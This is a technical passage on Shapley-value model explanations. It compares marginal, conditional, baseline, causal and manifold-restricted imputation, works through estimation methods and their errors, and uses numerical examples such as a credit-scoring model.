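On nine real datasets, TreeHFD's main effects and pairwise interactions leave 0.1% to 3% of the variance of XGBoost's predictions unexplained. For California housing they leave 1% unexplained, compared with 14% for the polynomial estimator of Ferrere and colleagues. The two XGBoost models had different settings, but the gap suggests that much of the 14% comes from the polynomial approximation rather than from higher-order interactions.

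On the housing data, the constraint also shrinks the interaction between longitude and latitude, from 16% of the output's variance with TreeSHAP to 4% with TreeHFD. TreeHFD's main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that is barely visible in TreeSHAP's.

### Where estimates become unstable

The functions for continuous features have a density in the denominator, so they become very large where data are rare. The threshold in step 3 limits this but loses some accuracy. The number of functions also grows quickly. For the superconductor data, with 81 features and polynomials up to degree 10, the pairs alone would need 324,000 functions for 21,263 rows. Ferrere and colleagues add that higher-degree polynomials can make the estimated effects violate the constraint more.

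The amount of computation TreeHFD needs grows exponentially with tree depth when there are many features. Random forests have deep trees, so Bénard prunes them before the decomposition. In the simulation, the error for the interaction of x3 and x4 is 0.29 for the pruned forest, compared with 0.04 for XGBoost. Small samples also increase the error, which totals 1.94 over all effects for 100 cases and 0.14 for 10,000.

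For categorical features, the main problem is that some combinations may never occur. If two binary features are never both 1, only three combinations remain to determine four functions (the constant, two main effects and the interaction), and the constant and main effects can already reproduce any model. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the solution with the fewest interactions, but they acknowledge that this is a choice and that nobody has established a best criterion.

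Strong correlation is a problem for all of these methods because it affects the decomposition itself. For two normal features with correlation ρ, the total mean squared error in the effects can be up to 1/(1 − |ρ|) times the mean squared error in the model. This factor is 5 at a correlation of 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. At 0.99, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the models 2x1 and 2x2 is only 2% of the variance of either model's predictions. Yet at (1, 1), replacing the first model with the second changes the generalized Shapley values of x1 and x2 from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, while the conditional ones change only from 1.01 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.01.

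## Estimating the conditional distribution

The examples so far compute conditional values from a distribution that we know exactly. With real data, the analyst has only a sample and must estimate the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for every subset of present features. The empty and full subsets are easy. For d features, that leaves 2^d − 2 conditional expectations to estimate per case, which is 254 for 8 features and 16,382 for 14.

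In a sample of 1,000 rows from the running example, only about 11 have x1 within 0.1 of 2. Matching on several features is much harder. If three independent standard normal features must each lie within 0.1 of zero, where the data are densest, only about 1 row in 2,000 qualifies. Every estimator therefore has to use rows that do not match, and the quality of the explanation depends on how well the assumption that justifies using them holds.

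### Sampling the absent features

One approach is to fit a model of the features' distribution, draw values for the absent features given the present ones, run the black-box model on each draw and average the outputs. It differs from the marginal estimator only in the source of the draws.

The simplest version assumes that the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let A be the set of absent features, μ the means and Σ the covariance matrix. Given x_S, the absent features are then also normal, with

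mean = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA

The analyst estimates μ and Σ from the training rows. In the running example, x2 given x1 = 2 has mean 0 + 0.8 · 1 · 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8 · 1 · 0.8 = 0.36. An average over 250 draws estimates the exact F_1 of 8.8 with a standard error of 0.11.

If a third standard normal feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the first two, its mean given x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 is 0.28 · 2 + 0.28 · 1 ≈ 0.83. The weights are 0.28 instead of 0.5 because the two present features carry much of the same information, and the inverse matrix Σ_SS⁻¹ corrects for this.

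Real features are often skewed, so *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland) also uses a Gaussian copula, which separates the shape of each feature's distribution from the dependence between features. The method uses ranks to transform each feature to a normal distribution, draws the absent features with the formulas above, and transforms the draws back. This works for any single-feature distribution, but it can represent only a restricted range of dependence, as *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) points out. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from many two-feature copulas.

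Aas and her co-authors' third method assumes no particular distribution. It weights each training row by its similarity to the case:

weight = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

Here D is the distance between the row and the case on the present features, adjusted for their scales and correlations, and σ is a bandwidth. The method fills in the absent values from the rows with the largest weights and computes a weighted average of the model's outputs.

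The bandwidth σ determines where the estimate falls between conditional and marginal imputation. With unlimited data in the running example, the estimate of F_1 is 4 + 4.8/(1 + σ²). This is 8.75 for σ = 0.1 and 6.4 for σ = 1, and it approaches the marginal value of 4 as σ grows. A small bandwidth gives little bias but uses few rows. With 1,000 rows and σ = 0.1, the estimate is about as precise as an average over 20 matching rows, so its standard error is about 0.4. Aas and her co-authors found that the method works well with up to about three present features. They recommend using similarity weights for those subsets and a normal distribution or copula for larger ones.

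Two other samplers are more flexible and also accept categorical features. Conditional inference trees group the training rows by their present features and draw the absent values from the group that matches the case being explained. Each subset of present features needs its own tree. VAEAC, a variational autoencoder that Olsen and colleagues adapted to Shapley values in 2022, uses one neural network for all subsets. During training, it hides random sets of features and learns a distribution for the hidden values given the visible ones.

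### Regressing the prediction on the present features

The analyst can also estimate F_S without modelling the distribution of the features. Since the conditional expectation minimizes the mean squared error, any regression that minimizes this error will estimate it. The analyst runs the black-box model once on every training row, regresses those predictions on the features in S, and evaluates the fitted regression at x_S.

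The regression must be flexible enough to fit the correct curve. In the running example, the correct curve for feature 1 is 2.8x1 + 0.8x1², but a linear regression fits 0.8 + 2.8x1. At x1 = 2 it gives 6.4 instead of 8.8, and adding more rows does not fix this.

Separate regressions require 2^d − 2 fits, but a single regression, often called a surrogate, can cover all subsets. Its inputs must have a fixed length, so the analyst copies each row once per subset, sets the absent features to zero and adds an indicator for each feature that equals 1 if the feature is absent. In the running example, the row (2, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), both with the target 7. The indicators distinguish a real zero from an absent value. For 1,000 rows, this produces 254,000 training rows with 8 features and 65.5 million with 16. With a neural network, the analyst can sample subsets during training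 instead of storing all these rows. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) also uses one network to approximate the expectations for all subsets.

### What path-dependent TreeSHAP computes

The original TreeSHAP algorithm estimates the expectations from counts already stored in a decision tree. It follows the case down the tree, taking the branch that matches the case at each split on a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the shares of training rows that went each way.

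Those shares depend on the features that the tree has already split on, but not on present features that appear further down. Take again the two binary features that agree in 80% of cases, with the model that returns 1 only if both are 1. We can write this model as a tree that splits on feature 1 first or on feature 2 first. For the case (1, 1), the restricted predictions and Shapley values are:

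| | F_∅ | F_1 | F_2 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| TreeSHAP, feature 1 split first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.15 |
| TreeSHAP, feature 2 split first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 and 0.45 |

In the tree that splits on feature 1 first, F_1 is the conditional value because the second split counts only rows with x1 = 1. F_2 is the marginal value because the first split counts all rows, including those with x2 = 0. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) says the error arises because the algorithm does not divide by the probability of the condition. The correct F_2 is 0.4, the share of rows where both features are 1, divided by 0.5, the share where x2 = 1.

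The two trees make identical predictions, but feature 1 gets three times the credit of feature 2 in one tree and a third of it in the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the same point with another pair of trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the algorithm matches marginal imputation when the features are independent, but in general matches neither marginal nor conditional imputation. The software now defaults to a different version of TreeSHAP, which computes marginal values from a background sample.

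A tree can still help estimate conditional values if its branch probabilities are correct. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) notes that these probabilities can be computed exactly for normally distributed features. In *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) instead fit a small tree to the black-box model's predictions and train classifiers at its splits that use the present features to predict which branch an observation takes.

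### Accuracy and cost

Estimates can be checked against exact values only in simulations. In their largest, Aas and her co-authors used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and an XGBoost model trained on 2,000 rows. They repeated the training ten times and explained 1,000 predictions in all. The mean absolute errors of the Shapley values were:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal imputation (KernelSHAP) | 1.18 |
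| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.18 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.53 |
| Normal distribution | 0.38 |
| Similarity weights | 0.31 |
| Similarity weights for up to three present features, normal distribution for the rest | 0.20 |

TreeSHAP was no closer to the conditional values than a method that ignores dependence.

Olsen, Glad, Jullum and Aas ran a broader comparison in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight normal features with correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbours, trained models on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. The samplers that assume a normal distribution or a Gaussian copula were usually the most accurate, as we would expect with normal data. On skewed features with nonlinear dependence, the normal sampler did worse, and VAEAC was the second most accurate, behind a sampler that assumed the correct distribution.

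Separate regressions improved relative to the other methods as the correlation rose. Projection pursuit regression, which sums smooth functions of weighted combinations of the features, was a strong choice at a correlation of 0.9. The ranking hardly changed with other training set sizes, from 100 to 20,000 rows. The main exception was marginal imputation, which became relatively more accurate with 100 rows because there was too little data to estimate the dependence well.

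The methods also spend their time differently. These are processor times for one of the more complicated simulated models:

| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Under 1 second | 37 minutes |
| Similarity weights | 4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| VAEAC | 1 minute | 38 minutes |
| Projection pursuit, one per subset | 1.7 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Random forest, one per subset | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
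| Neural network, one for all subsets | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

Sampling is slow here because it requires almost 16 million model calls (250 draws for each of 254 subsets and 250 cases). With a linear model, that many calls take about three seconds. The draws don't depend on the black-box model, so an analyst who explains several models of the same data can reuse them, but would have to refit the regressions for each model.

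### Tabular foundation models

Fitting thousands of separate neural networks was impractical until recently. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, makes this unnecessary. It takes the training rows and new cases together as input and returns predictions without further training. To estimate F_S, the analyst supplies only the columns in S, with the black-box model's predictions as the target.

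Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, add TabPFN to the earlier comparison. On real data, they score each method by the mean squared difference between the black-box prediction and the estimate of F_S, averaged over subsets and test cases. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would not score zero, since the absent features affect the prediction. The table shows the best score in each group:

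| Dataset (features, training rows) | Model explained | Marginal | Sampling | Earlier separate regressions | TabPFN, separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age (7, 3,133) | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes (10, 332) | Linear | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Red wine (11, 1,349) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income (14, 30,000) | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

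TabPFN does best for the two smooth models. Its lead for the diabetes model is tiny, and a linear regression gets 0.126 in two seconds, while TabPFN takes more than 12 minutes to get its best score. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it loses. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where most versions of TabPFN score between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as ignoring dependence. Random forests predict in steps, and regressions that also predict in steps approximate them better.

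TabPFN saves a lot of time when there are many subsets. For the census data, the best separate regressions took 35 days of processor time, while the fastest version of TabPFN reached 0.029 in 11 hours on a graphics card. The two times are not directly comparable, but many analysts who could not wait 35 days could wait 11 hours. TabPFN works badly when it is used once for all subsets, with absent features marked as missing. Its scores on the abalone data are then all above 5, probably because few of its synthetic training tables had whole columns missing.

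*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) also builds on TabPFN, but uses it to predict attributions from the data and the predictions, without access to the black-box model. It returns attributions that would be typical for such data instead of estimating F_S for a particular model.

### How estimation errors create and hide credit

An error in F_S passes directly into the effects and Shapley values. The table compares three estimates for the running example at (2, 1), assuming unlimited data:

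| Estimate | F_1 | F_2 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 and 0.4 |
| Similarity weights, σ = 1 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 5.2 and 1.0 |
| Linear regression | 6.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 and 1.6 |

An analyst could label any of these "conditional SHAP". In this case, linear regression gives the same Shapley values as marginal imputation. A wide bandwidth can also understate the credit due to a feature the model doesn't use. For F = 2x1 at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9, the exact conditional Shapley value for feature 2 is 0.9, but similarity weights with a bandwidth of σ = 1 give 0.45.

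Zhou and colleagues found much larger errors in a simulation with 13 normal features and 20,000 rows. They scored features by their Shapley shares of the output variance. The table shows three features of a linear model, in percent, when correlated features have a correlation of 0.9:

| Feature | Exact | Similarity weights | TreeSHAP | Zhou and colleagues' trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (used) | 8.88 | 2.94 | 11.68 | 9.14 |
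| 9 (unused, correlated with used features) | 5.47 | 14.95 | 0.09 | 5.49 |
| 11 (unused, independent) | 0 | 7.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Similarity weighting gives feature 11 a 7% share of the variance, although the feature is entirely unrelated to the output. The likely cause is noise in the estimates of F_S. When many features are present, each estimate depends on few rows and varies randomly from case to case, and a variance score counts this variation as explained variance. Over all 13 features, the shares estimated with similarity weighting were further from the exact shares than those estimated with marginal imputation.

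TreeSHAP makes the opposite error and gives feature 9 almost none of the credit it should get. Its column shows average absolute SHAP values rather than shares of variance, but an average near zero still means that feature 9 got almost no credit in any prediction.

### Confidence intervals

Most of these methods return a single number without estimating its uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the conditional version of SAGE, with the squared difference from the model's output as the loss. The method fits a copula to part of the data and uses it to estimate each feature's contribution for the remaining rows. It rotates the parts so that every row gets an estimate, then averages the estimates. The interval is the average ± 1.96 standard errors.

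If we estimate F_S from B draws and square the estimate's difference from the prediction, the result is too large on average by the variance of the draws' outputs divided by B. For x1 = 2 in the running example, this bias is 3.24/20 = 0.16 with 20 draws. To remove it, Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the difference from each half and multiplies the two differences. The errors of the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

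In simulations with 500 rows and five independent normal features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of repetitions. Correlation between the first two features, both of which the model uses, reduces this coverage:

| Correlation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

With 60 repetitions, each percentage is uncertain by several points, but the decline at high correlations is clear. Adding rows does not fix the decline, because the calculated standard error remains too small when features are nearly collinear. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

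Assuming the wrong distribution also makes the intervals unreliable. When the two features depended on each other more strongly at low values than at high ones, but the method assumed a Gaussian copula, coverage fell to 80% and 88%. The estimates were too low for one feature and too high for the other.

Gnasso also applies the method, again with a Gaussian copula, to 2,000 rows of the California housing data. All eight features are statistically significant, and median income is 2.9 times as important as latitude, the second most important feature. The intervals for latitude and longitude are probably too narrow, because the two are strongly correlated and, given the shape of the state, a Gaussian copula poorly describes how they vary together.

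## Which distribution answers which question

Better estimates of the conditional distribution help only someone who wants conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values are the right target. Part of their aim was to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by replacing its marginal approximation with a more accurate conditional one.

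### The case for marginal imputation

To decide what an explanation should explain, Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's true income from the income entered into a lender's model. The model is a program that turns the entered numbers into a score, so those numbers cause the score, however income, age and debt affect one another in the world.

To measure what a cause does, we set it and watch the effect. Entering a different income leaves the other entries as they were, so the absent features should keep their ordinary joint distribution:

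E[F(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_−S)]

The symbol do comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal restricted prediction. The equation needs no causal graph of the real features, because its only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output.

If applicants with high incomes tend to be older, observing a high income makes an older applicant more likely, but setting the program's income input doesn't change the age. Conditional imputation treats income as observed, so it gives income part of the credit for the effect of age. It can even credit an input that the program never reads, which Janzing and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

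The conclusion follows if we want to know how this program responds to its inputs. Some critics object to testing the program on inputs that no applicant could have. Others want an explanation of the applicant's circumstances as well as the program.

### The case for conditional imputation

Aas, Jullum and Løland developed their conditional estimators because they thought marginal values could give incorrect explanations of models with highly correlated features. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that two models should get the same explanation if they make the same predictions everywhere on the data manifold, the region of feature values where real cases lie.

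Suppose a dataset records each person's sex and a form of address, "Mr" or "Ms", that always matches it. If a developer changes a model to use the form of address instead of the sex column, its predictions for real people stay the same, and so does any bias in them, but the marginal value of sex falls to zero.

Frye and colleagues produced a similar result with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal value for sex was zero, but the two models had similar conditional values.

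A defender of marginal imputation can reply that the zero is correct, because the rewritten program does not read the sex column and the effect is now attributed to the form of address. The mistake is to infer that predictions no longer vary with sex. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help an auditor who checks only the protected column, and a developer can exploit that to hide the dependence on sex.

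Second, Frye and colleagues argue that marginal imputation can give the wrong reason for a prediction. They simulated datasets of 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual cases, separated the two groups perfectly.

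A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. Marginal imputation failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional imputation failed far less often. Marginal imputation fails because combining features from two ordinary cases with different hidden values creates an artificial outlier. The test is especially hard for it because the model's task is to detect unusual combinations, but anyone who wants to know why a transaction looks suspicious faces the same problem.

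Frye and colleagues also checked what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the questions. Shapley values based on the retrained forests' accuracy agreed with the original forest's conditional values. This is good evidence that conditional values show which features predict the outcome. It also means that conditional values reveal little about how a particular model works if that model is very accurate.

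### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

Users of all three imputations can appeal to Shapley's axioms, because the axioms apply to a game and each imputation turns the same model into a different game. The axioms therefore can't determine which imputation to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make this point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, then restate the axioms as conditions on the model and ask which methods still satisfy them.

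Conditional Shapley values fail the restated dummy axiom, which gives zero to any feature the model does not use. They also fail demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers that feature's attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model F = 100x1 + x2 and a dataset of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers feature 2's conditional Shapley value from 16.1 to −7.9.

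The drop makes sense as a description of the information x2 gives about the output, though it looks absurd as a description of the formula. In this dataset, x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1, so the output is high, whereas when x2 = 1 the output can be either 101 or 1.

Their objection that conditional values fail linearity is weaker, because these values are linear for a fixed list of features and change only when the list does. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Their example uses the models x2² and x1 and the case (5, 5), a combination so rare that it hardly affects the averages. Feature 2 gets 22.5 for x2² alone and nothing for x1 alone, but 13.25 for the sum of the models. The mismatch arises because their example treats each separate model as having only one feature. If both features count throughout, feature 2 gets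 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

Baseline Shapley values satisfy all the restated axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, no other method satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and independence from the units of measurement. *Explaining Risks* (2025) therefore uses baseline values for financial models, where analysts often know in advance that a risk should only rise with a certain feature.

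The theorem's conclusion depends on the choice of axioms. If we replace demand monotonicity with a proportionality axiom, integrated gradients becomes the unique method. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, proportionality requires the two features' attributions to be in a ratio of 5 to 1. Integrated gradients satisfies this with 180 and 36, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The theorem also doesn't specify the baseline, and four baselines in the running example gave feature 1 attributions from −2.5 to 5.

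Marginal values are averages of baseline values, so they inherit dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, but they can break symmetry. Suppose we explain the case (2, 2) for F = x1 + x2, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in only 10%, feature 1 gets 0.1 and feature 2 gets 0.9, although F is symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean explains more of the output's difference from its mean. Their reply is convincing if the reader wants a comparison with the average, which is what marginal values provide.

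### Objections to both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two distributions a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They object that conditional imputation requires the analyst to decide which columns count as players, with no obvious way to do so. Adding an exact copy of one column changes the credit of every feature, including those it does not copy.

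In the running example, the conditional values at (2, 1) are 5.8 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2. If the dataset also contains a copy of feature 2, the same formulas give 5.07 for feature 1 and 0.57 each for feature 2 and the copy. Together, the two identical columns get almost three times the credit that feature 2 got alone. Under marginal imputation, adding a copy that the model doesn't use leaves the values unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column is a protected attribute and another matches it perfectly, two auditors of the same model can report different figures for the attribute, depending on whether they include the second column.

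They object that marginal imputation extrapolates, and they give a case where this is unavoidable. Analysts often add a column computed from others, such as x3 = x1x2. Marginal imputation then evaluates the model at inputs where x3 is not the product of x1 and x2. If we write the running example as 2x1 + x2 + x3, the marginal Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1.2. These values are easy to read, but they differ from the 4.6 and 1.6 of the two-column version, even though both versions make the same prediction for every real case.

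Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values can guide action under either distribution. Take a model with a single feature, F = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, but someone who knows that their x is above average might conclude from the positive value that raising it further would help. The value correctly compares this person's output with the average, but it does not measure how the output would change if x changed.

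They conclude that Shapley values suit only narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that users often lack such an interpretation. Many data scientists in the study misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Two experiments with opposite winners

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that both kinds of value are meaningful and that the choice between them depends on the application. It supports this with one experiment for each kind.

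The first experiment concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. The data come from LendingClub, a lending website, and the model is a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, the experiment ranks the features by their Shapley values and then sets them to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment) fall much faster with the marginal ranking.

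This result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. For a logistic regression, the marginal value of a feature on the log-odds scale is β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is how far the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its mean, so no other ranking can do better on this test. For example, suppose the log-odds are 2x1 + x2, the case is (1, 1.8), and the features have a correlation of 0.8. The marginal values are 2 and 1.8, and the conditional values are 0.96 and 2.84. An applicant who follows the conditional ranking changes feature 2 first, which lowers the log-odds by 1.8 instead of 2.

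The experiment confirms that conditional values are a poor guide to changing a program's inputs, but it does not show that marginal values are a good guide for applicants. Applicants cannot set their age to the mean, and when they change one part of their finances, they usually change others.

The second experiment is about discovering which genes affect the response to a drug. It uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The response is simulated as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so the correct genes are known. The model is a Lasso regression, which gives many features a coefficient of exactly zero. The experiment ranks genes by the average size of their Shapley values and counts how many of the 40 appear near the top. The conditional ranking has more of them near the top.

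Marginal and conditional values differ here because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a strongly correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops the gene that affects the response, that gene gets a marginal value of zero, while conditional imputation still gives it a nonzero value. Conditional imputation also gives nonzero values to every other gene in the group, including those with no effect. It therefore produces a better list of candidates for laboratory tests, but it cannot identify which gene in a correlated group is the cause.

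Using a different model can achieve much the same thing. Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, also recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso when both were explained with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas computing the conditional values took six hours. This suggests that researchers who want to learn about the world should think about which model to fit before they think about how to explain it.

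### Causal Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues apply the do operation to the model's inputs, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the real-world features those inputs describe. If season affects temperature, setting the season changes the temperatures we should expect and therefore the model's prediction, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

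The answer then depends on why the features are correlated. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal explanations of the same data, and we can do the same with the running example, where the case is (2, 1) and the average output is 0.8. Each row below is consistent with a correlation of 0.8.

| Reason for the correlation | F_1 | F_2 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 affects feature 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 7.0 and −0.8 |
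| Feature 2 affects feature 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 and 2.8 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 4 | 1 | 4.6 and 1.6 |
| Each affects the other | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 and 0.4 |

The third row matches marginal imputation and the fourth matches conditional imputation. When only one feature affects the other, neither method gives the causal values. The causal values for the two possible directions lie on opposite sides of both methods' values, so assuming the wrong direction gives a larger error than using either method.

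The user must specify which row is correct, because this can't be determined from the feature values alone. Heskes and colleagues make this easier by asking only for a partial order, such as "season comes before weather". For features in the same group, the user also states whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing each other.

Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days at about 13 °C. Marginal values explain the two predictions in nearly the same way, attributing them mostly to temperature. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, so they distinguish a cool day in October from a mild one in December. Many people would find the causal explanation more natural, but Heskes and colleagues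 did not test this and say that user studies are needed.

Asymmetric Shapley values are an alternative that averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives the root cause all the credit for the influence it passes on. The assumed order affects the values even when the causal link has no strength. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are equally likely to take either value, and the model returns 1 if exactly one of them is "yes". When it returns 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. Declaring that feature 1 comes first changes these values to 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2.

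### Value functions that stay near the data

Other proposals try to keep the zero for unused features without evaluating the model on impossible inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, argue that even conditional values are open to manipulation. If the present values are rare, all the cases that share them are rare too, so a developer can alter the model there without affecting its measured accuracy. Their solution is to multiply the baseline restricted prediction by the density p of the input:

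v(S) = F(x_S, b_−S) · p(x_S, b_−S)

Inputs that rarely occur then contribute almost nothing. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which involve both the model and the density.

But the formula explains F · p rather than F. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives a counterexample with two independent standard normal features and the model F = exp(x1²/2). The density p contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels F, so F · p depends only on x2. Feature 1 therefore gets an attribution of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses.

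Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap instead. The analyst chooses a region Z that contains nearly all the data, fills in absent features as in marginal (or causal) imputation, discards every combination outside Z and averages the model's outputs over the rest. The values are close to the marginal ones when Z is large. Shrinking Z makes them less sensitive to strange model behaviour away from the data, but more sensitive to correlation between the features.

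ManifoldShap's values depend strongly on the size of the region Z. In the running example, if Z is the densest region that contains 99.9% of the data, ManifoldShap gives about 5.3 and 0.9, between the marginal and conditional values. If Z contains 95%, it gives about 5.9 and 0.4, which are close to the conditional values. ManifoldShap can also give credit to features the model doesn't use.

Taufiq and colleagues tested this with two features, x1 and x2, with a correlation of 0.85, and a model that returns x1. ManifoldShap ranked x2, the unused feature, first in 4% of cases, and conditional imputation did so in more than 30%. They then changed the model outside the 99.9% region so that it also depended on x2. Marginal imputation ranked x2 first in more than half of the cases after this change, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

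Taufiq and colleagues also repeated Slack and colleagues' 2020 attack, using data on criminal defendants and on crime in American communities. The attacked model used only race for realistic inputs and two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. They made these columns positively correlated with race. Marginal and conditional imputation both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

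These results probably overstate how well the method works. The attacked model changes its behaviour at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap uses, and a real auditor would not know where that edge is. Accuracy is also measured against the marginal value of the unaltered model, so conditional imputation scores lower for crediting correlated features, even though it is supposed to credit them.

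### Choosing an imputation

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting marginal TreeSHAP values by default, and discussing conditional values when features are structurally correlated, for instance when one column is a function of another. This is a sensible default for people who maintain a model, but other readers have different questions, and the answers can differ substantially, as in a credit decision.

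Suppose a lender's model predicts the log-odds of default as

F = −2 + 1.2d + 0.4u

where d is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and u is the share of their credit-card limit that they use. Both are standardized and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.7. The average log-odds are −2, a default probability of 12%. An applicant with d = 1 and u = 2 has log-odds of 0, or 50%, and the lender refuses the loan. The explanation has to divide a difference of 2.

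| Question | How to fill in absent features | Debt ratio | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model compute from these inputs? | Marginal | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| What does each feature tell us about the score? | Conditional | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Why this applicant and not that accepted one? | Baseline, with d = −0.5 and u = 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| What follows if card use drives the debt ratio? | Causal | 0.36 | 1.64 |

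**What does the model compute?** A developer checking the model needs the first row, because an error in the debt-ratio column would show up there under the debt ratio. If the model had interactions, the developer would also need to check how often the altered data rows describe impossible applicants.

**What can we learn from this feature?** Conditional values reverse the ranking. A card use of 2 suggests a debt ratio of 1.4, so someone who knew only the card use would expect log-odds of 0.48. Learning that the debt ratio is only 1 would be mildly good news, because it lowers that estimate to the actual 0. This is useful to a risk analyst deciding which figure to ask for first. It might mislead the applicant, because reducing card use to the average while the debt ratio stays the same lowers the log-odds by 0.8, not 1.5.

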